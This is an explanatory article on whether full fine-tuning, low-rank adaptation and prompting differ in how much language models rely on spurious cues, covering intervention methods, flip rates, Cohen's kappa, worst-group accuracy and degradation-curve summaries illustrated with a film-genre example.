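# Robustness to spurious correlations under full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation and prompting

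## Three ways to adapt a model, and what a spurious cue is

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. A multimodal model also takes in images or sound. After this first round of training, called pretraining, developers usually adapt the model to a task, such as reading scans or sorting films by genre. They can retrain the whole network on examples of the task, train a small add-on while leaving the network unchanged, or describe the task in the input.

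An adapted model can give right answers for the wrong reasons. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a 2018 study of pneumonia detection in which a network trained on chest X-rays from three hospitals had learned to spot a metal token that technicians lay on the patient. Each hospital puts the token in a slightly different place, so its position helped to predict how common the disease was. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, because the token predicts the diagnosis but has nothing to do with lungs. People usually choose between the three ways of adapting a model based on cost, so it matters in practice whether that choice makes this failure more or less likely.

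*FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies a task in which a model has to name a film's genre from its poster and a summary of its plot. The poster's colours and lettering correlate with genre, so a model can score well while making little use of the plot summary.

### Updating every weight, or adding a small matrix

A network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and most of them sit in large matrices. Full fine-tuning continues training on task data and updates all the weights. For the film classifier, a developer feeds in a poster and a plot, compares the output with the correct genre, computes the small change to each weight that would reduce the error, applies those changes and repeats the process with the next films. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, full fine-tuning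 typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. It produces a complete new copy of the model for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *LoRA* that one copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is their way round this cost. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training produces only a correction to it:

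W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA therefore has the same shape as W and can be added to it. The developer sets the rank, r, far below d and k. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of weights in B and A together as r × (d + k). A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights, while its rank-8 update holds 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original.

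Each row of A computes a weighted sum of the input, and the matching column of B sets the direction in which that sum shifts the output. A rank-8 update can therefore respond to eight independent patterns in the input and shift the output in eight independent directions. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one. They also multiply the update by a constant divided by the rank r, so that the other training settings need less retuning when the rank changes. They found that a rank of one or two was enough for good task performance with GPT-3, whose adapted matrices have a full rank of 12,288.

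LoRA and full fine-tuning differ partly by degree, since LoRA approaches the flexibility of full fine-tuning as the rank rises if the developer attaches updates to every weight matrix. Many experiments stop well short of that. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices (the part of the network that relates one position in the input to another), while Chung and colleagues also attached low-rank updates to the feed-forward layers. Two LoRA results may therefore come from quite different amounts of trainable capacity.

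The methods score similarly on ordinary tests. RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, averaged 87.2 with LoRA on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, and 86.4 with full fine-tuning, though Hu and colleagues took the fine-tuning figure from earlier work. Similar scores don't show whether the models rely on spurious cues. If the test films come from the same source as the training films, the same colours go with the same genres, so a model can score well by relying on colour.

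### Adapting through the input alone

A prompt-only method changes no weights. The developer writes an instruction, for instance to name the film's genre from its plot, and the model answers. The basic prompt in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a study of spurious correlations in models that read images and text, is an instruction to answer a multiple-choice question about a picture with only the letter of the option. An instruction without examples is usually called a zero-shot prompt.

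In-context learning adds labelled examples to the input. The developer supplies several posters and plots with their correct genres, then the film to classify, and the model continues the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit in GPT-3's input window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

It is unclear whether in-context learning, despite its name, involves learning from the examples. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a way of activating knowledge from pretraining. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it has already met, and *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, deliberately preserves that ambiguity. The difference could matter a good deal for spurious cues. A model that works out the rule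 from the ten films may also pick up a quirk of those films, while one that only recognises the task as genre classification would be less likely to.

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced prompt tuning, which places a short run of trainable vectors, called a "soft prompt", before the input. Despite its name, prompt tuning is not a prompt-only method. The soft prompt contains no words, and gradient descent on labelled task data sets its values, just as it sets the matrices in LoRA. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) therefore classes prompt tuning as parameter-efficient fine-tuning. A soft prompt of five vectors for an 11-billion-weight model has only 20,480 trained numbers. Lester and colleagues report that prompt tuning held up better than full fine-tuning when the test data came from a different domain. This finding concerns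 training with very few parameters, so it is not evidence that written prompts are robust.

### Cue and core

A spurious cue is an input feature that predicts the label in the adaptation data but is not relevant to the task. A core feature is one that the task definition makes relevant to the label. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) draws the same line for pictures: limbs are part of what a dog is, whereas the flowers or food that turn up beside an object only keep it company. In the film task the plot is core and the poster's colours are a spurious cue. (A model that gets only an instruction has no adaptation data of its own. There the task's data set, the one on which the other methods train, decides what counts as a cue.)

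Statistics alone cannot distinguish spurious features from genuine ones. Chung and colleagues ranked groups of features by mutual information with the label, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the label. Several of the 20 highest-ranked groups consisted mostly of features that their annotation marked as spurious.

Someone has to decide what is relevant, and people decide differently. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found four criteria for calling a correlation spurious, with some papers using more than one. The most common was failure to generalise to new data (44%), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), harmfulness (28%) and unlikeness to human judgement (18%). Only 12 papers relied on a causal definition, the standard one in statistics.

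These criteria can conflict sharply, as they do for film posters. A designer chooses a dark palette because the film is a horror film, and this link will probably hold for next year's releases, so the colours are a good feature by the test of generalisation. They are spurious only if the task is to classify films by their story. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what the developer wants and is rarely a property of the data. They seem right, and this limits what any experiment in the field can show. If a reader regards poster art as fair evidence of genre, no accuracy figure can establish for them that a model which uses it has failed.

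Standard training can lead a model to rely on a spurious cue. Suppose that half of 1,000 films are horror and half are comedy, and that 95% of the horror posters are dark and 95% of the comedy posters are bright. A rule that uses only colour gets 950 films right and the other 50 wrong (25 horror films with bright posters and 25 comedies with dark ones). *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that standard training minimises the average error, on which a small minority of the data, such as the 5% here, has little effect. If colour is also easier to learn than plot, the model will prioritise colour. The paper's alternative measure is the error in the worst group, where a group is one combination of label and cue. For the colour rule, that error is 100%.

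A challenge set is a test set built so that the cue no longer predicts the label. With 250 films in each of the four combinations of genre and palette, the colour rule's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%, which is chance. *LoRA Users Beware* (Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues, 2025) cites HANS as a diagnostic set of this type, which exposes shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. However, the inputs in a challenge set differ from those in the ordinary test set and may be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue.

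### Where the cue gets in

Pretraining is the source of spurious cues that all three methods share, because they start from the same weights. If the web pages and images used to train a model associate dark colours with horror, the model may bring that association to the film task before anyone adapts it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists avoiding spurious correlations among the advantages of zero-shot prompts, except for correlations that occur very broadly in the pretraining text. This exception is large, because many of the cues that researchers worry about are common associations of this sort.

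Full fine-tuning and LoRA both use task data to update a model's weights. Hu and colleagues give the same training objective for both, with fewer trainable parameters in LoRA, and nothing in that objective penalises reliance on a spurious cue. Low rank could plausibly help or hurt robustness. A small update has less room to store incidental patterns in the training set, which suggests some protection. But rank limits how many directions an update can use, not which ones, and a simple cue needs very few. If colour is the easiest pattern to learn, a low-rank update may learn it first. Sekhsaria and colleagues found that a rank-1 update was enough to make a model rely on a single planted token, so low rank does not guarantee robustness.

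With in-context learning, the cue can come from the examples themselves. A developer who draws ten films from the data set above will probably show the model mostly dark horror posters and bright comedy posters. Small samples also create cues by accident. If the prompt holds eight films, four from each genre, an irrelevant feature that is present half the time, such as the letter "m" in the title, has a 2 in 256, or 1 in 128, chance of matching the labels perfectly in one direction or the other. With a hundred independent features of this kind, at least one is more likely than not to match. Over thousands of training examples, such accidental correlations become negligible, while systematic ones like poster colour remain. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* favours examples in the prompt because they carry less risk of fitting the model to a large but narrow data set. Both points can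 be true because they concern different cues.

### Four ways to change the cue

An experimenter can test whether a model relies on a cue with an intervention, which changes the cue at test time but not the correct label. Unlike a challenge set, an intervention compares each input with an altered version of itself, so the experimenter can measure how many predictions stay the same (decision stability) as well as accuracy.

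Removal is the simplest kind. The experimenter covers the poster in flat grey and asks for the genre again. If the answer changes, something about the poster mattered, but it is harder to tell what, because the grey hides the lettering and figures along with the colours. It also hides information that a model might reasonably use when the plot summary is vague. The grey poster is also unlike the inputs the model learned from. Chung and colleagues, who use removal in their own robustness test, acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that removing features alters the input distribution. An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, because a model without useful information may fall back on a default genre that happens to match its earlier answer.

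Graded weakening fades the colours in steps. Plotting accuracy against the strength of the change gives a degradation curve, which shows whether a model fails gradually or all at once. Each point on the curve is ambiguous in the same way as a result from removing the cue entirely. The experimenter also chooses the scale, and there is no reason to think that fading a poster by half halves the strength of the cue for the model.

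Swapping gives the horror film a comedy palette and the comedy a horror palette. The colours are as informative as before, but they now point to the wrong genre, so swapping can distinguish reliance on the cue from loss of information. With the colours removed, the colour rule that scored 95% can only guess, and scores about 50%. A second model that classifies plots well but makes erratic predictions when the poster is grey might also score 50%, so removal cannot tell the two apart. After a swap on every film, the colour rule scores zero, while the plot-based model should stay close to its original score. In a task with two equally common genres, a score far below 50% means that the model is following the cue, because guessing alone does not push accuracy below chance. With more genres, the experimenter checks whether the errors land on the genre that supplied the palette.

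Some researchers swap the cue by selecting inputs instead of editing them. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, tests classifiers on pictures that reverse the training set's pairing of background and label. *SpurAudio* (2026) applies the idea to sound classifiers that learn each class from one or five labelled recordings. Accuracy fell when the background noise of a test recording matched that of a different class's labelled recordings, and it fell further when such matches were more frequent. The cue reaches these classifiers through a handful of examples, much as it would reach a prompted language model.

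Swapping also has weaknesses. Bright horror posters are rare in the training data, so the combination is unfamiliar even though each part is familiar, and swapping in a different palette can bring in other features too. A swap also makes the cue and the core feature conflict, so it shows which one the model follows when they disagree but not how much it uses the cue when they agree.

Insertion adds a cue to inputs that did not have it. Sekhsaria and colleagues put a date into every training text of one class, trained a model with LoRA at rank 64, and then put a date into all 25,000 test texts. The model assigned 24,686 of the test texts to class 0 when the date had marked class 0 in training, and 24,488 to class 1 when it had marked class 1. Because the effect appeared for both classes, it can't be explained by dates resembling one of them. Insertion shows that a cue is enough to change a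 prediction, and because the experimenter made the cue, its relevance is not in dispute. But a date planted in every example of a class predicts that class far more reliably than anything a designer puts on a film poster. The experiment therefore shows what the adaptation method can learn from tampered data, and how much it would pick up from ordinary film posters remains to be measured.

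## Measuring whether decisions stay the same when a cue is changed

An intervention gives the experimenter two predictions for each input, one from before the cue changed and one from after. Decision stability, or agreement, is the share of inputs on which the two match, and the flip rate is the remainder. With N inputs, where f(x) is the prediction for an input x and x' is the altered version of x:

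agreement = (number of inputs with f(x) = f(x')) / N

flip rate = 1 − agreement

Chung and colleagues use agreement in this sense when they remove spurious features. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, start from the principle of invariance, which holds that changing an irrelevant feature should not change a decision. They gave 11 language models pairs of short cases, from fields such as hiring and lending, that differed only in a name, a credential or the phrasing. Overall flip rates ranged from 1.1% to 7.7%. In one finance case, the answer changed from "buy" to "hold" when the advice came from a retail investor's blog instead of a JP Morgan analyst. As with film posters, whether that change is a mistake depends on whether the source of the advice counts as evidence.

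Neither formula uses the correct label, so an experimenter can measure agreement on unlabelled inputs. But this also means that agreement doesn't show whether a flip made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

### Harmful and helpful flips

A harmful flip turns a right prediction into a wrong one, and a helpful flip does the reverse. In a task with two labels, every flip is one or the other, so

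flip rate = (harmful + helpful) / N

change in accuracy = (helpful − harmful) / N

The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the number of decisions that flip from right to wrong and the number that flip from wrong to right, so large numbers of flips can cancel out. Suppose two models each sort 1,000 films into horror and comedy, and each gets 850 right before the experimenter greys out the posters.

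| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the change | 850 | 850 |
| Harmful flips | 50 | 150 |
| Helpful flips | 0 | 100 |
| Right after the change | 800 | 800 |
| Change in accuracy | −5 points | −5 points |
| Agreement | 95% | 75% |

The models look equally robust if we compare only their accuracy, but Model B's answer changed on 25% of the films and Model A's on 5%.

Helpful flips can also be evidence that a model relies on the cue. If a model called a bright horror film a comedy because of its poster's palette, greying out the poster may correct the answer. But this can explain only some of Model B's 100 helpful flips. In the data set from the previous section, the palette points to the wrong genre for 50 films in 1,000. If these films have the same make-up, at least 50 of the flips must have another cause, such as predictions so uncertain that any edit would change them.

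With more than two labels, a prediction can also change from one wrong label to another. These flips lower agreement but don't change accuracy, so they need to be counted separately.

### Correcting for chance agreement

Two sets of predictions will agree on some inputs by chance, and on more of them when a model gives the same answer most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic originally meant for comparing raters, corrects for this:

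κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets were unrelated but kept their proportions of each label. Kappa is 1 when the sets match perfectly and 0 when they match as often as expected by chance.

Suppose that agreement is 95%. If the model predicts horror for half the films both before and after the intervention, p_e is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and κ is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. If it predicts horror for 90% of them both times, p_e is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and κ is 0.13 / 0.18, or about 0.72. Both cases have 50 flips per 1,000 films, but in the second the model predicts comedy for only 100 films. Since the proportions stay the same, 25 of those predictions switch to horror and 25 horror predictions switch to comedy. A quarter of the original comedy predictions have therefore changed, which is hard to see from the 95% agreement alone.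 This matters for comparing adaptation methods, because a prompted model and a fine-tuned one may favour different labels.

In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) use kappa to compare a prompted model's predictions before and after a change to its prompt. They compute it only on items that the model got right in at least one of the two conditions, which makes the result depend less on accuracy. This leaves 850 films for Model A, whose predictions match on 800 of them (94%), and 950 for Model B, whose predictions match on 700 (74%). Under this restriction, repeating a mistake no longer raises a model's score, but the result also doesn't show how often the model repeats its mistakes.

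### What agreement misses

A model that labels every film "horror" has 100% agreement under any intervention. Its kappa is undefined because p_e is 1, which makes the denominator zero. More realistic models can also be stable for bad reasons. For example, a classifier that ignores colour and infers the genre from the lettering will pass a test that changes only the colours.

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, classified reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon into six categories, including battles and violence against civilians. They fine-tuned one of their models, AfroConfliBERT, on 81,104 African conflict events. Its flip rates were near zero when they altered the wording of the reports, but in Cameroon its false alarm rate for violence against civilians still differed by 8.4 percentage points between events with state actors and events with non-state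 actors.

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among all combinations of label and cue, can catch this kind of failure. The model that always answers "horror" scores zero because it gets every comedy wrong. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applies the measure to CivilComments-WILDS, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Two labels and eight demographic identities give 16 groups. The paper's method for reducing reliance on cues reached 70.1% in the worst group, the same as an earlier method that needed people to label the groups.

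Small groups make this measure noisy. The film data set has only 25 horror films with bright posters, so one film moves that group's accuracy by four percentage points. The lowest of 16 noisy figures also tends to be too low, because the minimum often comes from a group that did badly by chance.

Agreement also misses changes in confidence. If the probability of "horror" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the cue has had an effect, but the answer stays the same. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that measures comparing the full probabilities for each input detect effects far more readily than flip rates do. Unlike flip rates, which need only the answers, these measures require access to the probabilities.

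### Does the prediction follow the cue?

The cue-following rate puts a number on what a swap reveals. It is the share of inputs with a misleading cue on which the model predicts the cue's label:

cue-following rate = (predictions that match the swapped cue's label) / (inputs whose swapped cue points to a wrong label)

Suppose a model classifies films into ten genres and gets 300 of 1,000 wrong after the experimenter swaps their palettes. If the errors had nothing to do with colour and were spread evenly over the nine wrong genres, the model would choose the genre that supplied the palette in about 33 of them. If it chooses that genre in 240, it is following the colours. With only two genres, the wrong answer is always the one the cue suggests, so the cue-following rate equals the error rate after the swap and needs a baseline, such as the error rate when the cue is absent. If the error rate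 is 30% after the swap and 20% without the cue, the misleading cue may explain the 10-point difference.

*TIDE* (2023) points out that removing an identity term from a comment produces one altered text, while replacing it can produce many. With many replacements, the reported flip rate depends heavily on how flips are counted. If each of ten replacements has an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the average flip rate is 5%, but about 40% of comments will flip at least once.

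Ravuru and Srivastava first estimate cue-following without editing any examples. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a natural language inference data set in which the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86). For each such cue, they take the training examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label, and compare how often the model predicts the cue's label on these examples and on examples without the cue. A higher rate when the cue is present suggests that the model relies on it, but sentences with "never" may also differ from other sentences in ways that mislead the model.

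They therefore intervene on the cue. One language model removes it from the example with as few changes as possible, a short program checks that it is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is the same. If the probability of the label associated with the cue falls significantly on average, they conclude that the model uses the cue. BERT used nine of the ten features they tested and RoBERTa used six. In a separate test on sentiment, they found no such reliance. A correlation in the training data therefore does not reliably show what a given model has learned.

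The count of nine may be too high, however. When several suspected cues occur in one example, the default procedure removes them together and attributes the result to each one. The test also compares the fall in probability with zero. A prediction that is already close to certain can fall much further than it can rise, so almost any edit might lower it.

### Control edits, repeated runs and training seeds

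Comparing a cue edit with a control edit, which changes an irrelevant part of the input by about the same amount, helps show whether the cue itself affects decisions. Yang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model, 919 medical questions about patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, while paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%. The difference, about seven questions, is not statistically significant.

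Yang and colleagues explain that changing a patient's gender in a text also changes its words, so the edit combines an intended change with an incidental one. A control makes only the incidental change. In their main design, a language model paraphrases the input, altering nearly the same fraction of its tokens as the gender swap. They then resample the questions at random 1,000 times, compute both flip rates on each resample, and count how often the swap's rate fails to exceed the control's. An earlier medical study had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. With controls in place, only 5 of 120 tests reached significance, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. Yang and colleagues still found a clear gender bias in a task that infers people's occupations from their biographies.

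Matching the size of the edit matters because larger edits generally change more answers. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) uses a language model to judge the strength of each edit and computes a separate flip rate for each strength. Sekhsaria and colleagues planted a date in their texts, and a suitable control would be a string of the same length, inserted in the same place, that marked no class in training, such as a page number.

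Each model also needs its own control rate. Basu and Chakraborty estimated their noise level from 300 pairs of cases that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. About 5% of decisions flipped, and they used this figure as the baseline for all 11 models. It probably doesn't fit them all, since two of the models had overall flip rates of 1.1% and 1.3% when the names, credentials and phrasing changed. Their second check has a more basic problem. It compares the real swap in each case with 20 random word substitutions and requires the real swap to "win" in more than 55% of cases. As the formula is written, a case can count as a win only if its decision flipped, so the win rate can't exceed the flip rate. The highest flip rate they report for any field is 22.6%, so none of these fields could pass the check.

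The same issue affects comparisons between adaptation methods. Muki and Owolabi found that loaded phrases changed up to 66.7% of prompted models' labels on the Cameroon data, but very few of the labels from AfroConfliBERT and a Llama model they adapted with LoRA. Some of this gap may be due to the prompted models' lower accuracy, which was 62% to 70% on the same data, against 94% and 96% for the trained models. Less accurate models are often less certain, and an uncertain prediction flips easily after any edit. A fair test would have to compare how often each model's labels flip under loaded phrases and under neutral ones.

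Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a decision can also flip when the input hasn't changed. If a model answers "horror" with probability 0.9 each time, two runs on the same film disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. The experimenter can measure how often this happens by running the unaltered inputs twice, or reduce it by always taking the most probable answer.

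Results for full fine-tuning and LoRA also depend on the random seed used in training, which fixes the order of the training examples and, in LoRA, the starting values of the matrix A. Two runs with different seeds may score the same on an ordinary test while relying on the cue to different degrees. Suppose a fully fine-tuned model has 95% agreement on 1,000 inputs and a LoRA model has 92%. The margins of error from the choice of test inputs are about 1.4 and 1.7 points, so these two trained models probably differ. But if retraining with a new seed moves either figure by three points, the gap may be due only to the seeds and not to the methods. To compare the methods fairly, researchers can train several models with each and check whether the gap between the methods is large relative to the spread within them. Prompting has no training seed, but its results can vary in a similar way with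 the choice and order of the examples. Weber and colleagues dealt with this by drawing new examples for every test input.

### Stability of generated text

Agreement is a useful measure when the output is one label from a fixed list. Two summaries of the same article seldom match word for word, and a similarity score for the whole text can hide an important change, such as a reversed conclusion. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares outputs of LoRA-tuned models segment by segment.

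They split each output at its punctuation and represent each segment by the average of the model's internal vectors for its tokens. The distance between two segments is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is zero when the vectors point the same way. Because an edit can reorder or divide segments, the method does not simply match them by position. It looks for the matching with the lowest total distance, and it allows one segment to be shared among several partners (a calculation called optimal transport). Each original segment u then has a drift, d_u, which is its weighted distance from its partners. For U segments, the overall score is

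(1/U) Σ d_u + (1/β) log Σ exp(β d_u)

The left-hand term is the average drift, and the right-hand term approaches the drift of the worst segment as the constant β grows. If nine of ten segments are 0.02 from their partners and the tenth is 0.60 away, the average distance is only 0.078, so the extra weight on the worst segment is needed to reveal its large drift.

Li and colleagues use this score as a penalty during training, where the model processes the same reference summary for the original and the altered input. The score has not yet been shown to work for comparing two freely written outputs. For testing, they use measures of the whole output, which can conflict. When they added typing errors to biomedical articles, the ROUGE-L score of their T5-base model, which measures overlap with a reference summary, changed by 32%, compared with 5% for an earlier method called SMART. Yet their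 model's summaries stayed much closer in meaning to those it wrote from the original articles (a dissimilarity of 0.13, against 0.64 for SMART).

An average change can mislead, as accuracy can for labels, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. On news articles, Li and colleagues report an average ROUGE-L change of 0.0012 for their method, 81% below SMART's 0.0064. They also report separate changes of 0.0006 for typing errors, 0.0015 for synonyms and 0.0057 for paraphrases. These average 0.0026, but the average would be 0.0012 if the two smaller changes went in the opposite direction to the largest.

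None of these edits targets a spurious cue, and every method in the study uses LoRA, so the results can't show how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning or prompting. An experimenter could use the same segment-by-segment comparison to test a cue intervention against a control edit. But the comparison could score a reversed finding as a small drift, because the vectors for "the drug reduced deaths" and "the drug did not reduce deaths" may lie close together. Li and colleagues suggest splitting outputs into individual claims and giving more weight to those with names, numbers or conclusions, but they leave that for future experiments.

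## What counts as graceful degradation

Agreement describes a model at one setting of the intervention, for instance with every poster greyed out. If the experimenter fades the posters in steps instead, the degradation curve also shows how accuracy falls as they fade. Researchers call a gradual fall graceful. It is often preferable to a sudden one, but a model can also look graceful because its accuracy was already low before the intervention.

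### A term from fault-tolerant computing

The phrase "graceful degradation" comes from work on computers that keep running when some of their parts fail. *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems* (Borgerson and Freitas, 1975) analyses what makes two kinds of machine crash. A standby-sparing machine holds units in reserve, while a gracefully degrading one uses all its units from the start and carries on with fewer when some break. *Performability* (Meyer, 1992) describes aircraft computers developed for NASA that could drop their least critical tasks first as faults reduced their computing power.

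Meyer explains that classifying such systems as simply "up" or "down" is too coarse. Suppose a telephone network counts as working as long as it connects some minimum share of calls. Faults could cut that share a good deal without taking it below the minimum, and no failure would be recorded. Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, say that a system degrades gracefully if failures of its parts reduce its usefulness gradually. In their example, a lift that has lost its dispatcher software stops at every floor, which is slow but still gets people where they are going. A brittle system is the opposite extreme, where any single failure stops everything.

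Machine-learning researchers use "graceful degradation" to describe how models perform on damaged inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested image classifiers on 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity. They note that a classifier that degrades more gracefully than another may still make more errors on corrupted images. Chung and colleagues use the phrase to describe how accuracy changes as they suppress more of the spurious features.

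When a useful component such as a lift's dispatcher fails, the best one can hope for is a gradual loss of performance. A spurious cue is different because the model shouldn't need it. If plots are enough to identify a film's genre, a classifier's accuracy should ideally stay high and constant as the colours of the poster fade. Even a slow decline means that the model was using the colours.

### Four summaries of a degradation curve

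*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for one version of the degradation curve, the robustness–perturbation curve, on the ground that a test at one strength captures only a single operating point. That curve counts the inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst possible edit of a given size, so it cannot rise as the permitted size grows. Fading a poster is a fixed edit at each strength, so accuracy can go back up as the fading increases.

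Suppose an experimenter fades the posters in four steps and measures the accuracy of three models, in per cent:

| Strength of fading | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 78 | 75 | 71 | 66 |
| Model B | 80 | 67 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Model C | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

Write a(s) for the accuracy at strength s, with s running from 0 to 1. Four numbers summarise the curve:

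total fall = a(0) − a(1)

largest step = the biggest drop between neighbouring strengths

area = Σ (s₂ − s₁) × (a(s₁) + a(s₂)) / 2, summed over neighbouring strengths s₁ and s₂

half-fall strength = the s at which accuracy has lost half of the total fall

The area is the average height of the curve. For Model A it is 0.25 × (79 + 76.5 + 73 + 68.5) = 74.25. Half of A's fall is 7 points, which brings its accuracy to 73. Linear interpolation between the measurements at 50% and 75% strength gives a half-fall strength of 62.5%.

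| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fall | 14 points | 14 points | 0 |
| Largest step | 5 points | 13 points | 0 |
| Area | 74.25 | 68 | 66 |
| Half-fall strength | 62.5% | 13.5% | undefined |

A and B lose the same amount, but B loses nearly all of it at the first step. An experimenter who tested only the original and the fully grey posters could not tell A from B.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a framework for testing robots on delicate handling tasks, uses the area to capture the size and shape of a decline. The area separates A from B, but it can miss a sudden drop. A fourth model with scores of 80, 80, 78, 66 and 66 has the same total fall as A, the same area of 74.25 and almost the same half-fall strength (about 60%), but its largest step is 12 points, compared with 5 for A.

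Model C has the best total fall and the best largest step, yet A matches its accuracy on grey posters and is more accurate everywhere else. Hendrycks and Dietterich deal with this by reporting two measures, one based on the error rate on corrupted images and one based on how far the error rises above its level on clean images. Added up over the four faded strengths, C has the highest error rate (136 points, against 110 for A and 135 for B) but the smallest rise (0 points, against 30 for A and 55 for B).

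Hendrycks and Dietterich's own results show a similar split. Between AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the later ResNet-50, error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%. Average error on corrupted images, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, fell to 76.7, so ResNet-50 was clearly the better network to use on a blurred photograph. But they found no real progress, and possibly a slight decline, in how much error rises when images are corrupted.

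### The scale of the intervention

Three of the four summaries depend on how the experimenter numbers the strengths or which strengths they measure. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measured how much each severity level in a standard set of image corruptions distorts the picture. The levels were unevenly spaced, and for some corruptions the measured distortion did not rise steadily with the nominal severity.

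Uneven spacing between levels can change which model appears to drop more suddenly. If the five fading levels actually remove 0, 60, 80, 90 and 100% of the colour information, B's 13-point drop is spread over 60% of the scale, or about 0.2 points for each per cent of colour removed. A's last drop of 5 points occurs over the final 10%, or 0.5 points for each per cent, so A now has the steeper fall. Measuring every 5% might also show that B's drop is five small steps or a single large one. The largest drops of two models are therefore comparable only if both models are tested at the same levels.

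The ranking by area is safer here. A's curve never lies below B's, so A has the larger area however the experimenter stretches the scale. If two curves cross, the choice of scale can change which one has the larger area.

Whether a model fails abruptly can depend on how its input is changed. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) scored biological and artificial visual systems on how abruptly their accuracy collapsed as images got worse. One of the paper's measures of how a system compresses visual information was associated with more abrupt collapse in experiments that added noise, but with smoother decline in experiments that manipulated the image signal in other ways. These results don't directly concern spurious cues, but they suggest that the same film classifiers could rank differently when a poster's colours are faded than when its lettering is blurred.

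### A core-only model and chance as references

A spurious cue predicts the label, so removing it may remove real information. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) gives the example of a burning matchstick. The flame is spurious by the paper's definition, but its glare can hide the stick, and then the flame is the best evidence of a match. It is therefore reasonable for a classifier to lose some accuracy when the flame is removed.

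The right comparison is with a model trained on core features only. For the film task, this means training a second model in the same way on the same films, but with all the posters in grey. Suppose it scores 72%. Then 8 points of Model A's 14-point fall come from losing the information in the colours, since a model that never saw the colours also scores 8 points below A's original score. The other 6 points are a shortfall in what A learned from the plots, or in how well it copes with grey posters, which it never saw in training. If the core-only model scored 66% instead, A would have no shortfall.

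The core-only score also shows how far the cue can fade before a model that relies on it does worse than one that ignores it. With a reference of 72%, Model A stays above the reference until the fading reaches about 69%, while Model B drops below it at about 15%. None of the four summaries gives this information, which a developer would need if they expected next year's posters to be somewhat less colour-coded.

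*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) reports such a reference for Colored MNIST, a task built from pictures of handwritten digits. The label records whether the digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is also coloured red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other, but only 10% of the test set.

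| Accuracy in *Invariant Risk Minimization* | Training sets | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| The paper's method | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The paper's method scores nearly 17 points below the standard model on the training sets. Judging by the greyscale model, about 14 of those points come from giving up colour, which would affect any model that ignores it. On the test set, the method scores about 6 points below the greyscale model. The standard model scores 17.1% there, far below chance, because the test set reverses the cue, as a swap does. Fading a cue normally doesn't push accuracy below chance, so chance is the natural floor for that kind of test.

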